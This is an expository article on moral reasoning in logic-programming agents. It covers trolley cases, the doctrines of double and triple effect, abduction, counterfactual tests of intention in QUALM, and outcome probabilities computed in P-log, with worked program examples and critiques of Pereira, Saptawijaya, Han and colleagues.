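# Moral reasoning under uncertainty in logic-programming agents

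## Logic programs, trolley cases and kinds of uncertainty

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "this holds if those conditions hold", from which a computer derives conclusions. A logic-programming agent is software that uses such conclusions to choose its acts. Its program describes the situation, lists the consequences of each available act and marks some acts or outcomes as unacceptable. The computer then works out which acts remain. Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computer systems. They have written programs of this kind since the mid-2000s, often for thought experiments in which somebody must choose between one death and five.

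In the standard versions of those thought experiments, the facts are certain. The switch works, the side track leads where it seems to lead, and the man standing on it will die if the trolley is diverted. Real decisions seldom involve such certainty, so some researchers study what such an agent should do when it lacks some of this information.

### Why explicit rules

The usual argument for rules is that people can read them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that good behaviour alone does not justify trust in an autonomous system, because users also need to know why it acted as it did. A logic program makes this easy to explain, because each conclusion follows from a rule whose conditions depend on other rules and, ultimately, on statements of fact. Anyone who disputes a verdict can trace this chain and identify the line they reject. Many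 statistical models trained on large numbers of examples have no comparable chain.

Moral rules also allow exceptions, and logic programming has a standard way to express those exceptions. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), Pereira and Saptawijaya gave this as one reason for choosing logic programming. They also wanted a language that could generate possible decisions and their consequences, then rank them. Their stated goal was a toolkit in which users could write whatever moral rules they liked.

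A trace shows how a verdict follows from the rules the programmer wrote, but it doesn't show that those rules are right. Even Dyoub and colleagues, who favour the approach, found no existing system fully convincing as a source of moral behaviour that people could trust.

### A program of five lines

In a simplified version of one of the 2007 examples, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Ian stands on a footbridge above the track, next to something heavy that is either a man or a rock, and he could shove it into the trolley's path.

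```
1.  trolley_coming.
2.  man_near    ←  not rock_near.
3.  rock_near   ←  not man_near.
4.  five_saved  ←  trolley_coming, shove.
5.  false       ←  shove, man_near.
```

The names are labels that mean nothing to the computer. Line 1 is a fact, a rule without conditions. Line 4 is an ordinary rule under which the five are safe if the trolley is coming and Ian shoves the object. The word "not" in lines 2 and 3 is default negation, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. So line 2 means "a man stands there unless the program can derive that a rock does". Line 5, which forbids shoving a man, is an integrity constraint, a rule that rejects any solution in which all its conditions hold.

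Suppose for now that Ian does nothing. If a man stands next to him, line 3 does not apply, so no rule supports `rock_near`, and line 2 then supports `man_near`. The rules allow this case, and they equally allow a rock and no man. They don't allow both objects, because each would remove the support for the other, or the absence of both, because both rules would then apply. The program therefore has two answer sets, that is, two sets of statements that its rules jointly support. In answer set programming, the programmer describes a problem so that each answer set is one solution, and a general-purpose solver finds them all. A program may also have just one answer set, or none.

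No rule has `shove` as its conclusion, so the computer cannot derive it. The programmer can instead declare it an abducible, a statement that the program may assume. Given the goal `five_saved`, the computer looks for assumptions that would make the goal true without breaking a constraint. This search, called abduction, lets the program propose acts. Assuming `shove` makes the goal true through line 4. Line 5 then rules out the version with the man but allows the version with the rock.

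Three answer sets remain across both choices: Ian watches beside a man, Ian watches beside a rock, or Ian shoves a rock. Pereira and Saptawijaya got the same three from their longer program, then used a ranking rule to discard the second, in which Ian lets five people die even though there is a rock beside him.

Line 5 is the reason Ian may not shove the man. Whoever wrote that line had already made the moral judgment, which the computer only applied.

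Once the example program assumes `shove`, its only surviving answer set contains `rock_near`, so it infers from the decision to shove that the object is a rock. Lines 2 and 3 list the possibilities without probabilities, and the constraint removes the one in which shoving would be wrong. This is harmless if Ian can look at the object first. If he can't, he needs an estimate of how likely it is to be a man and a rule for how much risk of killing a man is permissible, and the program's five lines include neither.

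### The three trolley cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added many of its variations. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) starts from three cases. Each begins with a trolley running toward five people on the track. The conductor has fainted, and the banks are too steep for the five to get off in time.

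In Bystander, Hank can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one man. In Footbridge, Ian can push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The man's body would stop the trolley, and he would die. In Loop Track, Ned can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track that later rejoins the main one. A heavy man stands on the side track, and hitting him would kill him and slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. Is the action permissible in each case?

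Han and colleagues report that people say yes for Hank and no for Ian and Ned. The first two verdicts are well supported, but the third is doubtful. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked some 5,000 website visitors whether the act was permissible in versions of these cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses through another site, where they asked what the man in the picture should do.

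| Case | Hauser and colleagues: act is permissible | Awad and colleagues: he should act (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 89% | 81% |
| Loop Track | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 11% | 51% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the questions differ, and in the 2007 version of Bystander the person choosing was a passenger on the runaway train. Both samples were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of theirs were young, college-educated men. Still, the order of the three cases is the same in both studies and in each of the 42 countries. Neither study found a majority against Ned throwing the switch. A program that forbids him to throw it may follow a respectable principle, but it does not match what most of these people said.

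Hauser and colleagues included a fourth case to find out why judgments of the other cases differ. Footbridge differs from Bystander in several ways, including that Ian touches his victim and creates a new threat, while Hank redirects an existing one. So they compared Loop Track with a version in which a heavy object on the side track slows the train and the man merely happens to stand in front of it. Both cases involve throwing a switch and have the same death toll, but in the new version the man's body isn't used to slow the train. The share of people who judged the act permissible rose from 56% to 72%. The difference was real but fairly small, with an effect size of 0.17, compared with 0.78 for the difference between Bystander and Footbridge. The use of a person as a means therefore seems to explain only part of people's revulsion at the shove.

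### Double and triple effect

Most subjects in that study could not give a justification that accounted for their pattern of answers. Philosophers and programmers have turned to the principle of double effect as a possible justification. Han and colleagues adopt a short form of it, which permits harm to a person as a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but forbids harm to a person as the intended means to that good. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) gives a fuller version, which permits harmful side effects only if the good is also proportionate to the harm and there is no better way to achieve it.

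Hank passes because he would still save the five if the side track were empty. Ian fails because his plan would not work without the man's body.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a less strict version of the principle, in which harm as a means can be justified but needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect. A programmer has to choose between the strict and less strict versions. An integrity constraint such as line 5 bans harm as a means, however many lives it would save.

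Double effect forbids Ned's plan in Loop Track because it depends on the collision as much as Ian's does. But Thomson, who devised the original loop case, thought it permissible to turn the trolley, and asked what difference an extra bit of track could make. *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Otsuka, 2008) reports that most moral philosophers who have expressed a view on the case agree with her.

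Frances Kamm proposed the principle of triple effect to make room for that judgment. It separates acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur, and forbids only the former. Her example is a party whose hosts want to have fun. They would not hold it if they had to clean up alone, but they foresee that their guests will feel indebted and help. They hold the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm analyses Ned's case the same way. He turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. The trolley would then come round and hit them from the other side, but the man's presence prevents this. Ned acts because the trolley will hit the man, but he does not aim at its hitting him. Ian, by contrast, shoves in order that the trolley hits the man, so triple effect forbids his act, as double effect does.

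Liao doubts that the party and loop cases are alike. Having fun is a believable goal that has nothing to do with guests feeling indebted. Stopping the trolley from hitting the five from the front is hardly a goal anyone would have, because being hit from behind is just as lethal. Ned wants the trolley not to hit them at all, and for that he needs it to hit the man. Kamm replies to this kind of worry that Ned, unlike someone who intends the collision, need not be willing to do anything extra to bring it about, such as giving the trolley a further push if it were going to jump over the man. Liao answers with a guest who passes his enemy a tray of nuts at the enemy's request, knowing that the enemy has a deadly allergy. The guest intends to kill even if he has no backup plan. This seems a strong objection, at least to the claim that Ned's lack of further commitment shows that he doesn't intend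 the collision. Otsuka points out that Kamm herself raises problems for the principle and does not endorse it without qualification.

### Five things an agent may not know

An agent may be unsure of the facts. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a loop version of the trolley problem on a foggy day. The agent sees only part of the side track, assumes it is straight and diverts the trolley, which kills a man on that track. To test whether his death was a means of saving the five, they ask what would have happened if the trolley had missed him. On a straight track the five would still survive, so the death is a side effect and the doctrine of double effect permits the act. When the fog lifts and the agent sees that the track loops back, the same test shows that the death was a means, although only the agent's knowledge has changed.

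An agent may know the facts and still be unsure what its actions will cause. Han and colleagues revise the Footbridge case so that Ian shoves a man, hoping the man will land near a switch and throw it. The man may land on the side track instead, and the fall may kill him wherever he lands. Doing nothing also has uncertain results, because the five people on the track may manage to help one another off it.

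Sometimes the uncertainty is about what someone did. In another of their variants, a jury learns that a man died on the side track and that somebody saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw him push the man. Ian may have pushed him on purpose or bumped into him while running across a slippery bridge. Here the agent has to judge a past act by reasoning backward from the evidence.

Agents can also be uncertain about other people's intentions and beliefs. The man whom Ian shoves may survive and take revenge. The man on the loop has his back turned, and Ned cannot tell whether he will notice the trolley and step out of the way. The 2012 program assigns revenge a probability but does not model the man's reasons for it. The jury case combines uncertainty about intention with uncertainty about the act, since the verdict depends on both what Ian meant to do and what he physically did.

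Finally, an agent may not know which norm applies. Even if Ned had perfect information about the track, the trolley and the man, double effect would still forbid what triple effect allows. The programs use the same constraint against intentional killing for both principles, and the programmer changes only the definition that determines whether Ned's act counts as intentional killing. Saptawijaya and Pereira resolve the loop case by argument rather than probability, treating triple effect as a justified exception to double effect. Han and colleagues attach probabilities to events, to the results of acts and to what Ian may have done, but not to the principles themselves.

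### From the first trolley programs to a book

Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, is an author on all of this work. The 2007 programs covered six trolley cases, all with certain inputs, and ran on ACORDA, a system that looks ahead to the consequences of hypothetical decisions. The 2012 paper joined a later decision-making system, Evolution Prospection, to P-log, a language that adds random quantities and their probabilities to a logic program. Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2016 book, *Programming Machine Ethics*, covers research that includes QUALM, the system used for the foggy loop. QUALM can take in new information and reason about what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise. Welsh (2016), in *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics*, judged that the book went deeper and broader than any other then on the market,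 but observed that it is mostly about how to program norms and much less about which norms to choose.

In 2007 Pereira and Saptawijaya called the ability to compute moral decisions an indispensable requirement for autonomous agents and hoped their research would help to provide it. In the 2012 paper, Han and colleagues are more guarded, stating twice that they are proposing neither an ethics for machines nor an ethics for the people who use them. They offer a proof of principle that part of our understanding of ethical behaviour, even under uncertainty, can run as a program. They add that the work could serve as a starting point for giving machines ethics, a testing ground for ethical theories and a teaching aid. The proof of principle, however, requires only that the programs run and return the verdicts that their rules and numbers entail.

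## How the agent generates options and rules out intended harm

In each cycle of Evolution Prospection, the decision-making half of the 2012 framework, the agent takes in new observations, finds acts that would meet its goals, discards some and commits to one of the rest. ACORDA, the system behind the 2007 trolley programs, works in much the same order but evaluates a choice only by its immediate consequences. Pereira and Han extended the design in *Evolution Prospection in Decision Making* so that an agent could look several steps ahead, though the trolley cases need only one cycle.

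### One cycle of Evolution Prospection

A rule of this form turns an observation into a goal:

```
on_observe(Goal)  ←  L1, ..., Lt.
```

If the conditions L1 to Lt hold, the goal becomes active. The computer collects all the active goals, then searches for abducibles that would jointly satisfy them. In a trolley case, the observation is the approaching trolley, and the goal is to reach a decision.

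The agent may assume an abducible A only if this rule applies:

```
consider(A)  ←  A, expect(A), not expect_not(A).
```

The programmer writes rules for `expect(A)`, which give reasons to treat A as available, and rules for `expect_not(A)`, which give reasons to leave A out. In the 2007 Footbridge program, `expect(shove(X)) ← stand_near(X)` means that Ian can shove an object only if it stands near him. A capital letter marks a variable, so X can be any object.

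Prior preferences narrow the options further, before the computer has worked out any consequences. They have the form

```
a ◁ b  ←  L1, ..., Lt.
```

where a and b are abducibles. When the conditions hold, the agent may assume b only if it also assumes a, provided that a is available. The system translates this into an ordinary rule against b:

```
expect_not(b)  ←  L1, ..., Lt, expect(a), not expect_not(a), not a.
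```

In Pereira and Han's example, Claire drinks tea or coffee but never both, and prefers coffee when she is sleepy. If she is sleepy, this preference means that choosing tea would commit her to coffee as well. An integrity constraint forbids having both, so only coffee remains. If she also has high blood pressure, another rule makes coffee unavailable. The preference then has no effect, and she drinks tea.

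The computer then discards any combination of assumptions that breaks an integrity constraint and derives the consequences of the rest. Posterior preferences compare the results:

```
Ai ≪ Aj  ←  holds_given(Li, Ai), holds_given(Lj, Aj).
```

Under this rule, solution Ai is better than solution Aj if Ai has the consequence Li and Aj has the consequence Lj. The rule can also compare numbers, such as deaths or expected utilities. The agent then commits to a solution. Some commitments are permanent, some last until the agent reverses them, and others expire after one cycle.

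Pereira and Han also apply the cycle to a moral dilemma from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. In the program, she can choose either child, refuse, or toss a coin. If she has a special reason to spare one child, the `expect_not` rules remove both the killing of that child and the coin toss at the start. If she has no such reason, all four options go forward. A posterior preference for fewer deaths then discards refusal. Another compares the probability of guilt, which is set at 1 if Sophie picks a child and 0.5 if she tosses a coin. The program therefore selects the coin toss, but this result depends on the probabilities the programmer chose.

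### The three trolley cases with certain facts

Adapted from the 2007 and 2012 programs, Hank's case looks like this when every fact is certain. The abducibles are `watch` and `throw_switch`.

```
1.   trolley_coming.
2.   on_observe(decide)  ←  trolley_coming.
3.   decide  ←  consider(watch).
4.   decide  ←  consider(throw_switch).
5.   false  ←  watch, throw_switch.
6.   expect(watch).
7.   expect(throw_switch).
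8.   end(die(5))  ←  watch.
9.   kill(1)  ←  throw_switch.
10.  end(save_men, ni_kill(N))  ←  throw_switch, kill(N).
11.  intentional_killing  ←  end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
12.  false  ←  intentional_killing.
```

Lines 1 to 7 give Hank two acts to choose from and allow him only one. Lines 8 to 10 derive the outcome of each act. The label `i_kill` stands for an intentional killing, and `ni_kill` for one that is not intentional. Throwing the switch results in `ni_kill(1)`, so line 11 does not apply and line 12 rejects neither act. Both acts go on to the ranking, where one death ranks better than five, so Hank throws the switch.

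In Footbridge, shoving replaces throwing the switch, and line 10 gives way to this rule from the 2007 program:

```
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  ←  human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

Shoving the man now leads to `i_kill(1)`, so line 11 derives `intentional_killing` and line 12 rejects the solution. Watching is the only option left. The program ranks only solutions that pass the constraints, so it never compares five lives with one, and it would reject the shove even if five thousand people were on the track.

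Line 12 rejects the shove only because the programmer wrote `i_kill` in the rule before it. If the programmer changes `i_kill` to `ni_kill`, the program permits Ian to shove the man and then ranks shoving above watching. If the programmer makes the opposite change in Hank's program, Hank has to watch. The computer derives `kill(1)` in both cases, and nothing else in the program marks which killing is intentional.

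The Footbridge rule has a basis in the scenario, because it applies only when the object that stops the trolley is human. A companion rule gives `ni_kill(0)` for a rock, so when a man and a rock are both near Ian, the program chooses to shove the rock. The programmer noticed that the man's body stops the trolley, decided that this makes the killing intentional, and wrote that decision into the rule.

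For Loop Track, the programmer writes `i_kill` to apply double effect and `ni_kill` to apply triple effect.

| Case | Label for the man's death | Acts that pass the constraint | Act that ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | `ni_kill` | watch, throw switch | throw switch |
| Footbridge | `i_kill` | watch | watch |
| Loop Track, double effect | `i_kill` | watch | watch |
| Loop Track, triple effect | `ni_kill` | watch, throw switch | throw switch |

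Watching passes in every row. Pereira and Saptawijaya regard it as an omission and record its result as `die(5)` rather than as a killing, so the constraint can never reject it. The moral difference between killing people and letting them die is therefore another judgment the programmer made in advance.

The ranking, which stands in for the extra conditions in the fuller version of double effect, also has gaps. In the 2007 program, a rescue must lead to fewer deaths than watching, and if the number of deaths is equal, watching is preferred. But the rule doesn't compare one rescue with another. Suppose Hank could send the trolley down either of two side tracks, one empty and one with a man on it. Both rescues would lead to fewer deaths than watching, so the program would allow Hank to choose either track. A programmer who noticed this gap could fix it by adding another preference rule.

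Ranking solutions by deaths goes wrong when Ian doesn't know whether a man or a rock stands beside him. Of the three solutions in the five-line example, the program would discard both in which he watches, since shoving a rock kills nobody. It would then recommend shoving a rock that may not be there, as though Ian could choose what the object is. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this mistake with a separate ranking rule that keeps the solution in which he watches beside a man. ACORDA also lets an agent consult a sensor or another outside source before it settles the ranking, then search again with the answer, which would be sensible in Ian's position.

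### How QUALM derives the label

A constraint against intentional killing works only if the programmer has described the case in enough detail for the constraint to apply. Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge this difficulty in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* and offer the test that QUALM applied to the foggy loop. The test evaluates a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different: "If the harm had not occurred, the agent would not have achieved the goal." If the counterfactual holds, the harm was a means and double effect forbids the act; otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

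Ordinary rules alone cannot settle such a statement. From the rule `b ← a` and the observation `b`, the computer can abduce `a`. But reading the rule as an if-then statement doesn't establish what would have happened without `a`, because logicians count an if-then statement with a false condition as true whatever its conclusion. QUALM instead adapts a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, without the probabilities.

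1. Abduce the background. The computer finds assumptions that explain what actually happened, including both the harm and the success of the plan, and adds them to the program.
2. Impose the altered event. To remove an event E, the computer adds the condition `not make_not(E)` to every rule that concludes E, then adds the statement `make_not(E)`. No rule can now support E, but all the other rules stay as they were.
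3. Derive the result. The computer works out what follows from the altered program and checks whether the agent still achieves the goal.

The second step can also impose an event that did not happen, using an added rule, `E ← make(E)`. The change is temporary. QUALM assigns time 1 to the original facts and time 2 to the present, inserts the change at time 1.01, and can cancel it at 1.02.

Pereira and Saptawijaya demonstrate the method on two wartime bombings. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Without the civilian deaths, the war would have continued in the first case but still ended in the second. The test therefore forbids terror bombing and permits tactical bombing, as the doctrine of double effect does.

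Footbridge and Bystander work the same way. Two short programs are enough to test them:

```
Footbridge
1.  five_saved        ←  trolley_stopped.
2.  trolley_stopped   ←  man_killed.
3.  man_killed        ←  shove.

Bystander
4.  five_saved        ←  trolley_diverted.
5.  trolley_diverted  ←  throw_switch.
6.  man_killed        ←  trolley_diverted.
```

Had the trolley not killed the man, would the five still have survived? In Footbridge, the computer first has to explain `man_killed` and `five_saved`, and the only explanation is `shove`. It then changes line 3 to

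```
man_killed  ←  shove, not make_not(man_killed).
```

and adds `make_not(man_killed)`. Line 3 no longer applies, so nothing supports `trolley_stopped`, and without that nothing supports `five_saved`. The killing was a means, and Ian may not shove the man.

In Bystander, the explanation is `throw_switch`, and the alteration disables line 6. Lines 4 and 5 still apply, so the five survive. The killing is therefore a side effect, so Hank may throw the switch. Neither program contains the label `i_kill` or `ni_kill`.

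This is a real improvement on the 2007 method. Someone who doubts the verdict can check whether the rules describe the causes correctly, which is easier than checking whether a killing deserves the label "intentional". But the result is very sensitive to how the programmer divides up events. Line 2 has the man's death stopping the trolley, when what actually stops it is his body, dead or alive. A more careful programmer might replace lines 2 and 3 with these:

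```
2a.  trolley_stopped  ←  man_hit.
2b.  man_killed       ←  man_hit.
3a.  man_hit          ←  shove.
```

Removing `man_killed` now disables only line 2b. The trolley still hits the man and stops, and the five survive. By the same test, his death is a side effect, so Ian is allowed to shove him.

Double effect has a general problem, because an agent can nearly always describe the means narrowly enough to leave out the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The programmer can restore the verdict by removing `man_hit` instead of `man_killed`, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do in their program for Loop Track. That choice seems right, but the program cannot make it, so a person has to decide that hitting a man with a trolley is itself the relevant wrong.

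### Loop Track under double and triple effect

With longer names for its statements, Pereira and Saptawijaya's program for Loop Track is as follows, with `divert` as the only act available:

```
1.  five_saved       ←  man_hit.
2.  man_hit          ←  trolley_on_side, man_on_side.
3.  trolley_on_side  ←  divert.
4.  man_on_side.
```

If the trolley had not hit the man, line 1 would not have applied and the five would have died. The collision is a means of saving them, so the doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

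To apply triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a second counterfactual: "If nobody had pushed the man onto the side track, the trolley would not have hit him." In Loop Track nobody pushed him, and his presence there is simply a fact in line 4. The computer fails at the first step because it cannot explain a push when `push` is neither a fact nor an abducible, so the counterfactual is not valid. Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that the collision did not depend on anyone deliberately placing the man on the track, and that triple effect permits Ned to divert the trolley.

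In Loop-Push, by contrast, the side track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it. The rule `man_on_side ← push` replaces line 4, and `push` becomes an abducible. Assuming `divert` and `push` now explains the collision. Without the push, the man is not on the track and the trolley cannot hit him. The second counterfactual therefore holds, so triple effect forbids the plan, as double effect does.

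These are the verdicts that Kamm's principle should give, but the program reaches them by checking whether the agent put the victim in place, whereas Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons. In *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya loosen the principle further by describing it as tolerating an act done "even though" an instrumental harm will occur. This is looser because someone can act even though a harm will occur without acting because of it.

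The verdict on Loop Track also depends on a failed explanation. The program contains no push, so the procedure stops at the first step, before it predicts anything about a world in which nobody pushes the man. The counterfactual "if the man had not sneezed, the trolley would not have hit him" would fail in the same way, because the program contains no sneeze either. The man would have been on the track without a push, but the procedure's failure does not establish this.

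Saptawijaya and Pereira extend the loop case in a way that exposes the weakness. The man on the side track is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track. The agent learns only afterwards that a fat man was inside the cart. They say that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the fat man, which makes the collision with him instrumental. They then use triple effect to excuse the push.

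The printed rules do not produce the first of these results. In them, the cart is on the track and is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself. If the computer removes only the collision with the fat man, the trolley still hits the cart and the five survive. The man's death is therefore a side effect, so double effect already permits the push.

The excuse from triple effect is more worrying. It works because the counterfactual "if the agent had not pushed the fat man, the trolley would not have hit him" is false, and that is false because the program records the agent's act as `push(cart)`, not `push(fat_man)`. The program would record the same act for an agent who knew about the man and counted on his weight, so that agent would have the same excuse.

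### Missing facts and rival explanations

The first step of the counterfactual procedure can also fill in facts that nobody observed. In one of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, a library is closed. The program produces two explanations: it is the weekend, or it is a weekday and the librarians are on strike. If the programmer adds renovation as a possible cause, the program produces weekday renovation as a third explanation, unless a constraint allows renovation only at weekends. The program does not have to determine facts irrelevant to the library, such as whether an important guest is visiting the museum.

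It can leave these matters open because QUALM uses the well-founded semantics instead of answer sets. This semantics gives each program a single model in which a statement may be true, false or undefined. Under it, the two lines about the man and the rock in the five-line Footbridge program would leave both objects undefined instead of producing separate answer sets.

Those two lines would also be a problem in counterfactual reasoning. The procedure assumes that a rule's conditions cause its conclusion. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) supports this reading for abductive programs that are stratified, meaning that no statement depends on itself through default negation. In such a program, each choice of assumptions gives exactly one model, and an intervention affects only what comes later in the causal chain. The bombing and trolley programs are stratified, but the lines for the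 man and the rock are not, because each is present only if the other is absent. To reason about interventions, a programmer could make the man and the rock abducibles instead.

Often more than one background fits the evidence. Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a forest fire during a storm, with lightning and dry leaves. The storm explains the lightning, but there may also have been a barbecue. The counterfactual "if there had been no lightning, the forest would not have burned" is valid if there was no barbecue, but invalid if there was one, because the barbecue would have started the fire anyway.

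Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer the explanation without the barbecue because it assumes fewer events. They add that one could instead evaluate the counterfactual against every background, accepting it only if it holds in all of them (a sceptical evaluation) or if it holds in at least one (a credulous evaluation).

The choice between sceptical and credulous evaluation can decide the verdict in moral cases, and sceptical evaluation, though more cautious, can produce the more lenient judgment. Suppose a witness sees an agent divert a trolley, the trolley hit a man and the five escape, but fog hides whether the side track loops back. Under sceptical evaluation, the death does not count as a means, because the counterfactual fails if the track is straight, so double effect permits the act. Credulous evaluation counts the death as a means because the counterfactual holds if the track loops back,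 and double effect then forbids the act.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much, because a straight track and a looping one each take a single assumption. Even if assuming a straight track made the program shorter, that would not make the track more likely to be straight. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that leaving out probabilities amounts to giving each explanation a probability of either 0 or 1. Once the agent has picked an explanation, it reasons as if that explanation were certain.

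### Whether causes can show intention

Even with the right background, a causal counterfactual can give the wrong answer about intention, for example when an agent has more than enough harmful means to reach its goal. In another of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, two allied countries both bomb civilians to frighten an enemy into surrender. If either country had killed nobody, the other's bombing would still have ended the war, so the test counts both countries' killings as side effects.

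Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this problem by treating the allies as one agent and removing both sets of killings at once. The war then continues, so the test forbids the bombing. This repair is reasonable, but it requires the programmer to know beforehand which harms belong to the same plan. The problem can also arise with a single agent. If Ian shoved two heavy men off the bridge and either would have stopped the trolley, the test would count each death, taken separately, as a side effect.

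A harm can also be necessary to an outcome without being part of anyone's plan, as when an agent doesn't know about the victim who stops the trolley. QUALM can avoid some of these errors because it evaluates the counterfactual using what the acting agent knows.

The test is more convincing for a logic-programming agent than for a person, because the agent's program contains the rules that led it from an act to a goal. If every route to the goal passes through `man_hit`, the agent's plan depended on hitting the man, and it's hard to see what further evidence of intention such a simple system could provide. Pereira and Saptawijaya also suggest using inspection points, which let a program check whether it has already adopted an assumption for some other purpose. A consequence that the program finds only through such a check is a side effect. This method seems closer to intention than the causal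 test, since it depends on why the agent assumed something, but it still applies only to agents whose reasoning can be inspected.

Han and colleagues judge a human agent's intentions by what the agent must hope for. They argue that Ned, in Loop Track, intends to use the man even if the man might step out of the way, because Ned would throw the switch only if he hoped that the man's body might slow the trolley. Similarly, they argue that Ian, in the original Footbridge case, would hope that the man died if the man might get off the track in time.

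The argument about Ned is plausible. The one about Ian goes too far, because Ian needs only that the man stay on the track. In their revised Footbridge case, where Ian needs the man alive, Han and colleagues conclude that triple effect permits the shove, which double effect forbids. Their program for that case contains no statement about hope or intention and no constraint against intentional killing, so the conclusion comes entirely from the discussion in the text.

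Work on the logic of intention suggests that the gap is deep. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) starts from the observation that agents do not intend every side effect they foresee. It argues that a logic of intention should not even require someone who intends one thing to intend everything they know to be equivalent to it. For example, Ian may be certain that the trolley will stop if and only if the man dies, yet intend only that it stop. A causal program can represent the stopping and the death as separate events, but its causal rules don't show which of them he intends.

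### A logic with intentions written in

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) takes a different approach by making intention part of the language. It uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, a first-order modal logic that combines reasoning about events and their effects with operators for states of mind such as belief and intention. A companion paper, *Strength Factors* (2017), states that the conditions of double effect require both. In this logic, "the shove causes the man's death" and "Ian intends the man's death" are separate statements, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

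Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise increasingly strong versions of double effect, including triple effect, and use them to simulate scenarios that researchers had tried on human subjects. They propose that an engineer could either build an agent that obeys the principle from the start or add a checking layer to an existing system. That system could be anything from a planner to a neural network, as long as it exposes a few parameters of its model.

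The approach avoids having to infer intention from causes, but a programmer or another system must supply the statements about intention. If a programmer writes "Ian intends the man's death" by hand, the logic relies on that statement much as the 2007 program relies on its `i_kill` label, although the logic can draw more conclusions from it. If another system supplies the statements, the verdict is only as reliable as that system's description of its own aims.

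The richer language also makes proofs harder to automate. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that logics for ethical theories and modal logics built for other purposes place different demands on automated reasoners. Using only a fragment of the calculus, they sketch an algorithm that would help with some parts of proof automation.

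## How the probability of an outcome is computed

A program can separate means from side effects without probabilities, but it then needs them to rank the remaining acts when the agent doesn't know what those acts will lead to. In a revised version of Bystander, Han and colleagues suppose that the five people on the track may manage to help one another off it. Throwing the switch still kills one man for certain, but Hank no longer knows how many people will die if he only watches.

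The 2012 framework computes the probability of an outcome in P-log. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (Baral, Gelfond and Rushton, 2008) introduced this language, which adds probabilities to answer set programming. P-log's probabilities are degrees of belief, and they depend on everything else in the program.

### The program for the five people

In a notation close to that of the original language, the uncertain part of the revised Bystander case looks like this:

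```
1.  person = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.
2.  helped : person → boolean.
3.  die : person → boolean.
4.  random(helped(P)).
5.  random(die(P)).
6.  pr(helped(P) = true) = 3/5.
7.  pr(die(P) = true | helped(P) = false) = 1.
8.  pr(die(P) = true | helped(P) = true) = 2/5.
```

Lines 2 and 3 declare two attributes, which are quantities that take one value (here true or false) for each person P. Lines 4 and 5 make them random attributes, so chance determines each value unless somebody sets it deliberately. Lines 6 to 8 are probability statements, in which the vertical bar means "if". Each person gets help with probability 3/5. A person who gets no help dies, and a person who gets help dies with probability 2/5.

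No line gives the probability that a person gets no help. P-log fills such gaps with the principle of indifference, which divides the remaining probability equally among the values without a stated probability. Here there is only one such value, so it gets the remaining 2/5. If an attribute had three possible values and the programmer gave one of them probability 1/2, the other two would get 1/4 each.

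P-log also forbids two random selections from setting the same attribute at once, so if an event has two independent causes, each needs its own attribute. Baral and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Russian roulette in which the player fires two six-chamber guns, each loaded with one bullet. The program has a random attribute for each gun that represents whether its shot is fatal and is true with probability 1/6. An ordinary rule derives the player's death if either attribute is true. The player survives only if neither gun fires a bullet, which has probability 25/36, so he dies with probability 11/36.

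### From possible worlds to a probability

The computer first translates the program into ordinary answer set programming. Line 4 becomes a rule that each person either gets help or doesn't, and line 5 becomes a similar rule about dying. Each answer set of the translated program is a possible world. With only one person on the track, there would be four of them:

| Gets help | Dies | Weight of the world |
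|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| yes | no | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| no | yes | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| no | no | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The weight of a world is the product of the probabilities of its random values. Multiplying them assumes that whatever determines whether help comes is independent of whatever determines whether help is enough. Survival can still depend on help, as it does in line 8.

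Next, the computer divides each world's weight by the total weight of all the worlds, so that the results add up to 1. This step, called normalisation, changes nothing here because the weights already add up to 1. To find the probability of a statement, the computer then adds up the normalised weights of the worlds in which it is true. The person dies in two of the four worlds, so the probability of death is 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64.

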